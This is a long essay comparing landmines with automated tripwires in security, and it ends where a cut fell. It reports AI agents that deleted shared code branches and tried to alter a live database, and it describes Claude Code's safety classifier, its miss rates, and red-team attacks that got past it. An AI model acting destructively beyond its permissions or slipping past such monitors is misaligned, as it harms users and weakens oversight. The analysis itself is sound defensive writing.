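# What landmines teach about automated tripwires in AI security

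## What victim-activated weapons and automated tripwires are

A landmine is an explosive device placed in, on or near the ground. It is a victim-activated weapon, meaning that the person or vehicle it hits sets it off by being present, coming close or touching it. A command-detonated weapon, by contrast, goes off only when a person decides, at that moment, to fire it.

Many defences in computer security are built in a similar way. A program watches network traffic, log-ins or commands, and when a reading crosses a threshold, it cuts the connection, locks the account or stops the process. An automated tripwire is a rule of this kind, which responds when a set condition holds, without a person approving the response. Companies now also put these rules around AI systems, partly to keep attackers out and partly to stop the AI itself from doing damage. Mines have a longer and far grimmer record,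 and anyone who designs or approves an automated tripwire can learn from it, as long as they keep in mind how the two devices differ.

### The parts of a mine

Fourmilab's *Common anti-personnel mines* lists the PMD-6 among the most frequently encountered types. It is a very simple mine, a pressure-activated blast charge in a wooden box. The sensor is the surface that takes the weight of a foot, and the firing condition is enough weight on it. *What is a landmine?*, a guide from the Swiss demining foundation FSD, puts that weight at around 5 kg for a pressure mine. The firing mechanism then detonates the charge almost instantly. The mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer or detect that a war has ended.

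Hours or decades can also pass between a soldier burying a mine and somebody stepping on it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), coalition forces got through the minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003, yet civilians were still suffering from those mines years later. Mines also change over time, so the condition that sets one off after twenty years may not be the one the soldier chose. As the wood of a PMD-6 rots, the mechanism can shift, and the mine often sets itself off or stops working. FSD warns that other mines grow more sensitive with age.

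Hundreds of landmine models exist, but their triggers matter more here than their casings. A tripwire mine, which uses a physical wire, can fire at a pull of as little as 2 kg. Many tripwire mines scatter fragments. The OZM-72, for instance, throws its charge 0.6 to 0.9 metres into the air before it bursts, with a lethal radius of 25 metres, so it can kill people other than the one who trips the wire. Pressure mines fire when someone steps on them. Armed groups also build their own mines, with pressure plates, pull-switches or infrared sensors that detect a passing person. ICRC's *IEDs and the Mine Ban Convention* (2019) cites reports that the improvised plates often fire at 10 kg, the weight of a young child.

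Anti-vehicle mines carry a much larger charge and generally need more than 100 kg to set them off. People on foot can therefore pass over them while the mechanism is sound, but a loaded bus can set one off just as a tank can. Soldiers sometimes bury an anti-vehicle mine beneath or beside an anti-personnel one, and then a single footstep can set off both.

The directional fragmentation mine shows better than other types what victim activation adds. It sprays metal in the direction the enemy is likely to come from. *What is a mine?*, from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, says soldiers can rig it to a tripwire or fire it on command. The explosive and the fragments are the same either way, but a tripwired mine hits whoever trips it, while a soldier firing on command can look first and choose. Landmine Monitor explains that the Mine Ban Treaty makes the same distinction, prohibiting victim-activated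 anti-personnel mines but leaving room for some command-detonated use.

### The parts of an automated tripwire

The clearest digital example is a tripwire around an AI agent. An agent is a program in which a language model picks a step towards a goal, carries it out by running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page, and uses the result to pick the next step. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way. It is useful because it acts without waiting for instructions, but this also lets it do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository, and another in which an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database.

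Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. In "auto mode" a second model, the classifier, takes over that job for any action with real potential for harm. It has the same parts as the PMD-6:

- The sensor is the classifier's view of the session. It receives the user's messages and the commands that the agent proposes. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the verdict.
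- The firing condition is a match with one of more than twenty default block rules, such as those against mass-deleting cloud storage or switching off logs. A fast yes-or-no check comes first, and a slower check with written reasoning re-examines whatever the fast one flags.
- The effect is a refusal. The command does not run, and the agent receives the reason along with an instruction to look for a safer path.
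- The wait runs from the day an engineer writes the rule to the day some stranger's agent meets it.

Such a device can fail through a false trigger, when it fires on a person, program or event it was not meant for, or a missed threat, when a real threat does not set it off. In Anthropic's tests, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff, and it let through 17% of the dangerous actions in a much smaller set of 52 real cases. The fast check alone missed only 6.6% of threats but blocked 8.5% of harmless commands. Anthropic added the slower check to remove most of those false triggers, which also increased the number of missed threats.

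Mine designers face the same trade-off. A child will set off a pressure mine with a 5 kg threshold as readily as a soldier will. Raising the threshold above 100 kg spares the child but also lets infantry walk across the mine without setting it off.

### What a tripwire can do when it fires

The mildest response is that of an alarm-only tripwire, which reports that its condition was met and does nothing else. Claude Code has one too. A probe scans web pages and files for planted instructions, and when it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text the agent is about to read.

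Blocking goes a step further and refuses the event itself. Between July and September 2026, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, stopped 18.2 million network-level floods without a person approving any individual block (Cloudflare, 2026). In these distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, many machines send junk traffic to one target until it can no longer serve anyone.

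Quarantine cuts a machine off from others on its network but leaves it running. When Microsoft's Defender software detects signs that an intruder is using a laptop, it can isolate the laptop by blocking most traffic while keeping open the connections that investigators need. It can also suspend a user's account if an intruder has stolen the password.

A ban shuts the user out of a service. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. These totals do not separate bans that software imposed alone from bans that a person ordered. They also do not give an error rate, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans.

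A shutdown trigger is an automated tripwire that stops an AI agent, a model or the computers it runs on. Claude Code has a small one. If its classifier refuses three commands in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent's whole course of action and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

A larger shutdown trigger would stop a model altogether. Suppose a developer monitors the files that make up its model and automatically switches off every running copy if those files start leaving the data centre. The shutdown might foil a theft, but it would also cut off all the model's users at once, whether or not the alarm was right.

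A counter-attack, or hacking back, targets computers the defender does not own. A company being flooded with traffic might have software that automatically breaks into the machines sending it and disables them. Many such floods come from home routers, cameras and similar devices that an attacker has hijacked, so the software would often attack another victim's property.

### Why such defences are spreading

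The usual argument for leaving a person out of the decision is speed, and for floods it is hard to rebut. Cloudflare found that 96% of the attacks it counted in the third quarter of 2026 ended in less than ten minutes. Its report on the first half of the year described record-breaking floods that lasted 35 seconds (Cloudflare, 2026). An analyst who had to approve each response would mostly do so after the attack had ended.

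The argument is more contested for break-ins. In a news report, Coker (2026) writes that Microsoft's annual security review found AI has shortened what follows a break-in from days to minutes. During this stage, intruders hunt for passwords, move from machine to machine and copy data out. Microsoft advises investing in AI-based defences, which it also sells. Its researchers grant that none of the attack methods is new. Earlier in the year, Microsoft (2026) also described attackers as having the same aims as before but working faster.

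*Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) calls the talk of "machine speed" vendor marketing. MalwareTech is Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017. Language models are slow compared with some older worms. Hutchins points out that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled its count of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable one within ten minutes.

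The history shows that attacks were fast before AI. It does little to support requiring human approval, though, because nobody could have approved a response to Slammer in time either. Hutchins's argument for preventing attacks instead of reacting to them with AI is more persuasive. Microsoft's own account gives it some support, since much of what its testers exploit in log-in systems has nothing to do with AI and comes from users and programs having more access than they need. Limiting that access would leave fewer places that need a tripwire.

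The other reason is that people who must approve everything stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one approval request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and the comparison counts only dangerous commands caught, not harmless ones refused. Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026.

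### What the two have in common

A person who sets a mine or an automated tripwire decides in advance what kind of event will trigger it, without knowing who will cause that event. A soldier sets a mine to explode when anything presses on it with 5 kg, and an engineer sets a tripwire to block any command that resembles a mass deletion. Writing as an ICRC adviser, Davison notes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or victim triggers the strike, rather than the user. A soldier cannot lay a mine for one particular person, as ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* observes, so the casualty may be a child, a soldier or anyone else nearby.

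For this reason, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The same category includes more elaborate systems that compare sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings that a device treats as a target. The ICRC holds that the human who activates the weapon makes the decision, and it rejects some proponents' description of the system as deciding. It concludes that, before activation, the commander has to judge every strike that could follow, whoever might trigger it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active.

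That duty comes from the law of war, and no such law binds an engineer who writes a block rule. But the same reasoning applies, because whoever approves an automated tripwire approves all of its firings at once, including those on people the approver never considered.

Human supervision varies more. An operator supervises most autonomous weapons other than mines, such as the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and can call off an attack, but nobody supervises a mine this way. Automated tripwires range between these cases. A Claude Code user can see a refusal and switch to another mode, while Cloudflare's filters have usually finished before anyone looks.

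### Where they differ

Mines and automated tripwires differ most obviously in the harm they do. Anti-personnel mines take off limbs, burn and blind people, while most digital responses kill nobody and many do no lasting damage. After a false trigger in Claude Code, the agent typically just has to try again. A customer's security team can reverse every automatic action that Microsoft Defender takes, and Defender's device isolation has a time limit. But reversing an action does not recover the hours lost. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams hesitate to use automatic responses because they can disrupt the business. In a hospital, a few hours without computers could hurt patients.

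Developers can also change software after they release it, but a buried mine changes only by decay. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier with invented misdeeds, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the share of those attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. A single repair can reach every user, but so can a single mistake. A mine explodes once, in one place, while a faulty rule keeps firing everywhere it is installed until somebody notices.

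Finally, the party that sets off a digital tripwire may not be the one that bears the response. A shutdown trigger may stop the same agent whose command set it off, so people are affected only through the work they were relying on. But when a tripwire suspends a stolen account, it locks out the rightful owner along with the intruder who triggered it, even if it works exactly as designed.

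## Why anti-personnel mines were judged indiscriminate

Mines were already killing bystanders in 1904, when Russia and Japan went to war and both laid naval mines on an unprecedented scale. These mines exploded when a ship struck them. They sank warships very effectively, but they also sank neutral merchant ships, and some broke loose and drifted down the coast of neutral China among fishing and trading boats. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation reported that the mines had killed between five and six hundred civilians, as the historian Richard Dunley recounts in *Mines*.

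Britain wanted a ban. Germany opposed it, as expected, and so did the United States, whose government decided that having a cheap, flexible weapon outweighed the humanitarian objections. The delegates settled for a narrow treaty. It prohibited unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines had to become harmless only if they broke loose, so those that stayed in place could remain armed indefinitely.

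Human Rights Watch later cited the one-hour rule as an early case of states rejecting weapons that no human controls. Docherty, in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, overstates the rule by describing it as covering all sea mines. The delegates restricted drifting mines but still allowed anchored mines that exploded when any ship touched them.

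Even the narrow treaty soon failed. Herbert Asquith, the British prime minister, called mines "a hellish device", but by October 1914 he was ordering their use "on a Napoleonic scale". Dunley attributes the failure largely to mines being cheap and effective. Each navy also expected its opponents to lay mines, so each prepared to lay them too.

### From careless use to a banned weapon

The law of war had long required armies to spare civilians, but states did not define indiscriminate attacks until 1977, in article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, if the weapon or method cannot be directed at one, or if the effects of the weapon or method cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. In each case the attack must also be of a kind that strikes soldiers and civilians without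 distinction.

A soldier can break this rule with an ordinary rifle by firing into a crowd. Even a careful user would break it with some weapons, such as a contagious disease, which nobody can confine to enemy troops.

It is not obvious whether a mine can be aimed like a rifle or is as undirected as a disease. A soldier does aim a mine in one sense, by choosing where to bury it. If only enemy patrols use a path, a mine under it is directed at them. But the soldier has aimed at a place, and other people may come to it.

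States at first treated mines as lawful weapons, like rifles, and restricted how they could be used. Protocol II of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, set the rules for mines. In 1996 states tightened the protocol and extended it to civil wars. The ICRC's legal fact sheet, *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, lists the duties in this Amended Protocol II. An army may not direct mines against civilians or use them indiscriminately. It must take feasible precautions, remove its mines after the fighting, and follow further rules on detection, records, warnings and self-destruction.

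Under the amended text, whether a use is indiscriminate depends mostly on placement. Soldiers must lay mines on or against a military objective. If they are unsure whether a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is a military objective, they must presume that it is not. They also may not treat several separate targets in a town as one large target and mine everything in between. An army that follows these rules may lawfully lay anti-personnel mines.

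The weakness of the law on mines was that armies might not follow it. In 1996 the ICRC commissioned a study of 26 conflicts since the start of the Second World War, which officers from 19 countries endorsed. *Anti-personnel mines* (Droege and Brehm, 2025) summarises the study's findings for the ICRC's legal division. Even professional armies found it extremely difficult to mark and map mines in battle as the law and their own doctrine required, and they rarely did.

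Campaigners wanted a complete ban, but the CCW talks worked by consensus, so any heavy user of mines could block one. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the talks and set a fourteen-month deadline for willing governments to write a treaty among themselves, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa.

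Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. Article 2 defines these as mines "designed to be exploded" when somebody is present, comes close or touches them, and whose explosion will disable, wound or kill people. The 1996 Protocol had covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode this way. The drafters dropped "primarily" in 1997, so a manufacturer could no longer argue that a mine had some other main purpose.

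Placement no longer matters under this treaty, which prohibits a mine inside a fenced and mapped army base just as it prohibits one in a playground.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the legality of their anti-personnel mines depends on whether such mines are indiscriminate by nature. Human Rights Watch (2025) calls them inherently indiscriminate. If that is right in law, no army may use them, because the general ban on indiscriminate weapons binds every state. Droege and Brehm write more cautiously that the mines have indiscriminate effects, and attribute to "some" the view that they are indiscriminate by nature.

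### Three arguments against the mine

Critics of mines usually make several complaints in one breath. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, writes in its FCNL guide to landmines that they cannot distinguish a civilian from a combatant, and in the next sentence that they do not follow ceasefires. These are different faults, and a designer could fix one and leave the other. It helps to give the arguments names:

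- The trigger argument is that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child.
- The foresight argument is that the person who laid the mine does not know whom it will hit or when. Even a mine with an excellent sensor would have this fault, because nobody looks at the situation before it fires.
- The persistence argument is that the mine stays armed after its purpose has gone, whether because the war has ended or because the front has moved.

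All three objections apply to an ordinary anti-personnel mine, so looking at such mines alone cannot establish which one was decisive. The treaty's treatment of other devices is more informative.

| Device | Can the trigger tell soldiers from civilians? | Does a person choose whom it hits, and when? | Does it stay armed for years? | Banned in 1997? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary anti-personnel mine | No | No | Yes | Yes |
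| Self-destructing anti-personnel mine | No | No | Not if the timer works | Yes |
| Ordinary anti-vehicle mine | Only crudely, by weight | No | Yes | No |
| Command-detonated charge | A person looks instead | Yes | Not without an operator | No |

How long a mine lasts does not explain which mines the treaty bans. It bans an anti-personnel mine that destroys itself within a month but allows an anti-vehicle mine that can lie in a road for decades. This was not an oversight, because negotiators had argued at length about short-lived mines before the 1996 amendment. Droege and Brehm point out that the definition does not distinguish between devices by how long they remain victim-activated.

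The foresight argument is stronger because it explains why a soldier may fire a directional mine by cable but may not attach it to a tripwire, a contrast Docherty relies on. But a soldier who buries an anti-vehicle mine knows no more about who will set it off than one who buries an anti-personnel mine, so both kinds would be illegal if foresight had decided the question.

The remaining argument is that the treaty's members rejected a trigger that any human body can set off. It fits every row as long as a crude ability to discriminate counts for something. In *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment for the *Yale Law Journal*, John Lewis (2015) credits anti-tank mines with a rudimentary ability to discriminate because they explode only under a large vehicle, and he thinks this is why the treaty permits them.

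Governments were probably also more willing to give up anti-personnel mines than anti-vehicle mines because their own officers saw less military value in them. In the 1996 study, officers judged that anti-personnel mines had only "limited military utility", whereas many armies still relied on anti-vehicle mines to stop tanks.

Persistence was still much of the motive for the ban, though article 2 of the treaty does not use it to define which mines are banned. The preamble describes the harm mines cause "for years after emplacement", and the sight of farmers losing legs in peacetime helped persuade the public.

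The boundary between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines is somewhat blurred. Some anti-vehicle mines have an anti-handling device, which explodes if someone tries to move the mine. Under article 2 of the Mine Ban Treaty, this device alone does not make them anti-personnel mines. Campaigners and many member states hold that an anti-vehicle mine is still banned if a person can set it off by accident, for instance through a tripwire, but other members disagree.

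The three faults can also occur separately in software. Suppose a company blocks all traffic from one country during a flood and lifts the block two hours later. The block didn't persist, but its trigger was so crude that every honest customer in that country lost service. Now suppose a rule deletes any file that exactly matches a known virus. Its trigger is about as accurate as a trigger can be, but the engineer who wrote it cannot foresee that one of those files will be a sample on a researcher's machine, and an expiry date would not help the researcher.

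### The American case for short-lived mines

In November 1996 the United States introduced a UN resolution urging governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines. A year later the Clinton administration declined to sign the treaty because it would have barred American forces from using mines in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) describes how the policy changed after that. Obama barred the use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea in 2014, Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

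The Bush administration made one commitment in 2004 that lasted through all of this. It announced that after 2010 the United States would not use "persistent" mines anywhere, meaning mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves. The United States therefore accepts the persistence argument, but it disagrees with the treaty over whether mines with reliable timers are still objectionable.

The fullest official statement that little of the problem remains came in 2020, when Mercado, speaking for the Pentagon in *Landmine Policy*, argued that giving up mines would put American soldiers' lives at risk, particularly early in a war against a larger force. He said commanders could use mines responsibly with modern safeguards, and put the chance of an American mine still being active after its set period at 6 in 1 million.

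Pete Hegseth returned to this position in a memo of 2 December 2025, which withdrew Biden's policy. The Pentagon (Department of War, 2025) argues that minefields let fewer troops slow an attacker and push him towards places where American firepower can hit him. Its interim rules require every activated mine to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a back-up that deactivates it. The rules set no geographic limit. Regional commanders can authorise the mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and they notify the Secretary afterwards.

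The memo ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March 2026. FCNL's guide covers events from that month and still describes the memo as current policy.

Droege and Brehm had answered the case for short-lived mines earlier in 2025. Some timers fail, probably more often on a battlefield than in a test. Artillery can scatter so many mines that even a low failure rate leaves many live ones behind. People clearing the ground afterwards have to treat every mine as dangerous, whatever its specification. FCNL adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that self-destructing mines from the 1991 Gulf War had failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported. Mercado's figure describes the stock of 2020, so this finding does not refute it, but it is a good reason to ask how the Pentagon arrived at that figure.

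These replies all concern persistence, and better engineering could in principle answer them. Droege and Brehm also reply that while a short-lived mine is active, its effects are as indiscriminate as those of any other victim-activated weapon. This objection is harder for an engineer to address, because for up to 30 days the mine will go off if a child triggers it, just as a PMD-6 would.

For those 30 days, the United States relies on the answer from 1996, that commanders will choose the place carefully and warn civilians where they can. This is most convincing on a front line that civilians have already left. It is much less convincing for mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, because the soldiers who deliver them have trouble recording where they fell, let alone marking the spot.

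The memo also goes further than a timer by allowing the armed forces to buy systems that an operator can switch on remotely when a threat is imminent or probable and switch off when it subsides. Such a system would narrow the foresight gap, since someone would at least be checking whether an enemy was nearby. It would still be victim-activated while it was on, unless the operator also chose each detonation.

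### Five withdrawals and an attempted suspension

In the summer of 2025, five countries on or near Russia's border gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each exit took effect six months later, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026. The treaty has 162 remaining members, according to Global Rift. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

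All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Russia is not a party to the treaty and has mined Ukraine heavily. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that this has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", because Russia has been free to use a weapon that Ukraine had renounced.

This argument is about necessity. It disputes the other judgement behind the 1997 treaty, that armies lose little by giving up mines. A government could fully accept the trigger argument, that a mine cannot recognise a soldier, and still conclude that it needs mines to survive.

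Droege and Brehm defend that judgement with the 1996 study, which found that minefields were quick to breach with the right equipment and useful only when defenders were firing on whoever tried to cross. A panel of senior officers reaffirmed the conclusions in 2004. Droege and Brehm also cite the commanders of the Latvian and Estonian armed forces, who publicly supported the same assessment in 2024. Both governments still filed to leave the treaty the next year.

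The study is now thirty years old, and Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive offers some evidence against its conclusion, because dense Russian minefields slowed it badly. But those fields mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, and Russian drones and artillery covered them, so it is hard to say how much the anti-personnel mines contributed.

The ICRC lawyers reply that the law of war binds both sides, regardless of who started the fighting or whether the enemy obeys it. Treaty members promised never to use the mines "under any circumstances", which includes a war of survival. Under the withdrawal clause, a country that is at war when its six-month notice period ends also stays bound until the war is over.

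That clause allowed Poland to leave the treaty but not Ukraine, so in July 2025 Ukraine tried to suspend it instead, with a law "to suspend the operation" of the treaty. The law relied on article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state can sometimes stop being bound by a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. That argument is hard to make about a treaty on weapons of war, because its drafters plainly foresaw wars. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance work, considers the suspension "without legal effect". At a meeting in December 2025 that Ukraine did not attend, the treaty's other members agreed that it does not allow suspension.

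In 1914, too, governments that disliked mines laid them because they expected the enemy to. New use and production of mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

### Would rules suit autonomous weapons better than a ban?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have taken the Mine Ban Treaty as their model. Docherty argues that states banned victim-activated mines because no operator controls when they explode or whom they kill, and that weapons which select and attack targets without human control should be banned too. This foresight argument is not quite the one that determined the treaty's scope in 1997, since the treaty did not ban anti-vehicle mines, which are also victim-activated.

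Lewis thinks the 1996 Protocol is a better model for autonomous weapons than the mine treaty campaigners have chosen, because these weapons do not share the mine's worst faults. Their owners will probably be able to track them and switch them off remotely, which would remove most of what he calls "temporal indiscriminateness". The weapons might also become able to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and some could operate where there are no civilians, such as a robotic submarine in an isolated stretch of sea.

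He would therefore set conditions on use. A weapon with poor sensors might be legal on an empty battlefield but illegal in a city. Rules could also depend on whether the enemy wears uniforms and whether an operator can cancel an attack. Commanders who sent such a weapon into a crowded town would be held responsible, much as if they had shelled it.

Lewis also argues that partial compliance by the countries with the most advanced weapons is better than a ban they never sign. The United States, Russia, China and India all refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty but, he wrote in 2015, had generally kept to the milder 1996 rules. He concedes that a ban can also create a stigma that influences countries outside it. Global Rift's account supports this concession, since even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years.

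Events since then have weakened the case for both approaches. Russia is bound by the 1996 Protocol, and its conduct in Ukraine counts against relying on milder rules. The ban has lost five members in a single year. But a ban is easier to verify. An inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine in a member's arsenal, beyond the few it may keep for training, has found a violation. Under the Protocol, the inspector would have to learn where soldiers laid the mine, what they were aiming at and what precautions they took, quite possibly during a war.

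Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and regulating the rest. Its distinction between people and objects resembles the one article 2 makes between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines.

### Spring guns

Judges had dealt much earlier with a domestic version of the same device, the spring gun. This is a firearm fixed in place and connected to a wire, so that it shoots an intruder who walks into the wire. English landowners used spring guns against poachers.

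The courts at first largely tolerated spring guns. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), the Court of King's Bench refused compensation to a man shot by a spring gun while gathering nuts in a wood, because he had known the guns were there and taken the risk. The decision was unpopular, and in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns against trespassers, with an exception for protecting a house at night.

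*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) arose from a shooting before that Act. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden, and after a theft he set a spring gun there without putting up a notice, because he wanted to catch the thief. The gun shot a nineteen-year-old who had climbed the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's stray peahen. The court held Holbrook liable. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, called it inhuman to set such a gun without warning.

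Unlike the youth with the peahen, Marvin Katko was not a false trigger. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people kept breaking into, and in 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. Katko broke in to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. Although he was a thief and the gun was meant for thieves, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of $30,000 against the couple in *Katko v Briney* (1971).

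Katko v. Briney rests on the rule that an owner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person, and this rule applies well beyond guns. If Edward Briney had been sitting in the bedroom, he could not lawfully have shot a man for stealing jars, so he had no right to rig a gun to a wire to do it. The accuracy of the trigger did not matter, because the shooting was unlawful even against the intended target.

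The rule judges a spring gun by whoever happens to walk in, so an owner whose gun hits a murderous intruder may escape liability by luck. California's Supreme Court rejected this rule for criminal cases in *People v Ceballos* (1974), after a man's trap gun shot a teenage burglar in the face. The judges reasoned that a person at the scene might realise there was no need to shoot, which a device cannot do, and that the next person to enter might be a child or a firefighter. This combines the trigger and foresight arguments and comes close to the reasoning behind the mine ban.

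The in-person rule would not have banned mines by itself, because a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy soldier by hand. The rule is easy to apply to automated tripwires. If an administrator may lock a suspicious account on the company's own network, they may also automate the lock, though questions about accuracy and harm remain. If they have no right to break into a stranger's computer, using a program to do it doesn't give them one.

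## Who sets off mines: the casualty record

About 84% of the 6,929 people known to have been killed or injured by mines in 2025 were civilians, and half of those civilians were children. These figures are from *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the yearly count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), an article in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that at least 1,955 people died and 4,930 survived with injuries, which leaves 44 whose fate is unclear. The total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* by MAG, a British charity that clears mines.

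Two countries account for half of the total. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country for the third year running. The army and the militias fighting it both lay mines there, and nearly two-thirds of the country's townships are now contaminated to some degree. Casualties in Myanmar rose from 545 in 2022 to 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*.

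Syria had 1,602 casualties, over 50% more than the year before, because many more civilians were walking over mined ground. Families began going home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, often across land that soldiers had mined years earlier.

Most victims were doing something ordinary. The groups ICBL-CMC lists as most at risk include herders, foresters, scrap-metal collectors, cashew pickers in Senegal and women gathering shea in remote parts of Benin. Many know the danger but enter mined areas anyway because they have no other land to farm or no safer route to school.

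### How the counts are made

Landmine Monitor's researchers compile their figures from government reports, aid agencies, conflict databases and other public sources. They do not count casualties in war zones themselves, so their totals are minimums and can change a great deal as more sources come in.

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), published in June, listed 745 casualties for Myanmar, all from UNICEF. By November the researchers had added other sources and raised the figure to 1,891. For Nigeria they counted 296 casualties from a database of conflict events, while the Nigerian government had reported 577 from anti-personnel mines alone. The government's number matched a UN tally in which a third of the incidents were airstrikes and artillery fire, so part of the gap comes from what the researchers and the government each counted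 as a mine.

The totals also include casualties from explosive remnants of war, which are shells, grenades, bombs and other munitions that failed to explode or that an army left behind. A mine is a victim-activated weapon, so one that kills a farmer has worked as designed, while an unexploded shell that kills a farmer was fired at something else and failed to explode on landing. The figure of 6,929 includes both kinds of death.

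In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now*. The figure for factory-made mines had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* puts total casualties for the year at 6,279, so these two kinds of mine caused about 58% of them. Explosive remnants, anti-vehicle mines and unidentified devices caused the rest.

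This matters especially for the figures on children. Children are more likely than adults to pick up explosive objects, often because they mistake them for toys, but the objects they pick up are more likely to be stray grenades and bomblets than buried mines. In the preliminary data, the share of children was 66% in Afghanistan, which is littered with old ordnance, but 21% in Myanmar, where anti-personnel mines had caused two-thirds of the casualties in 2024. "Half were children" therefore fairly describes the harm done by leftover explosives, but it probably overstates the share of children among people who step on mines.

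The 84% civilian share covers only casualties whose status was recorded, and the 50% covers only civilians of known age. The civilian share was 90% for 2024 and 95% in the preliminary figures from June. It may have fallen to 84% simply because the researchers found more records of soldiers, so the fall does not show that mines became more likely to hit soldiers instead of civilians.

Armies often keep their casualty records secret. The preliminary count for Ukraine in 2025 was 275, which is very low for a country where two large armies face each other across some of the densest minefields in the world. If 84 of every 100 recorded casualties are civilians, and armies report only one in five of their own, then the 16 recorded soldiers represent 80, and the true civilian share is 84 out of 164, or 51%. The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, and civilian casualties in remote places also go unrecorded,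 so the true share could be above or below 84%. But even at 51%, mines and other leftover explosives would kill or injure about as many civilians as soldiers.

### Why the civilian share is not an error rate

A false positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off a trigger, so the 84% is not one. Calculating that rate for a minefield would require a count of the civilians who came into contact with a mine without setting it off, and nobody keeps one. The rate is close to 100% for civilian adults who step squarely on a working pressure mine. An enemy soldier who does the same is just as likely to set it off, because the mine cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

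The civilian share is closer to a measure of precision, the share of firings that hit a real threat, because both are based on mines that went off. It is still a poor measure because researchers count people, not explosions. A mine that hits a family of five is counted five times, and one that kills only a goat is not counted. The other 16% may also include soldiers hit by their own army's mines.

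Companies that run automated tripwires can make the same mistake with their own records. For example, the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned are only a minimum for the number of wrong bans, much as 6,929 is a minimum for the number of casualties.

### Harm to the side that lays them

Armies lay mines to protect their own soldiers, so casualties among those soldiers are a direct test of the weapon. American records from three wars show quite different results.

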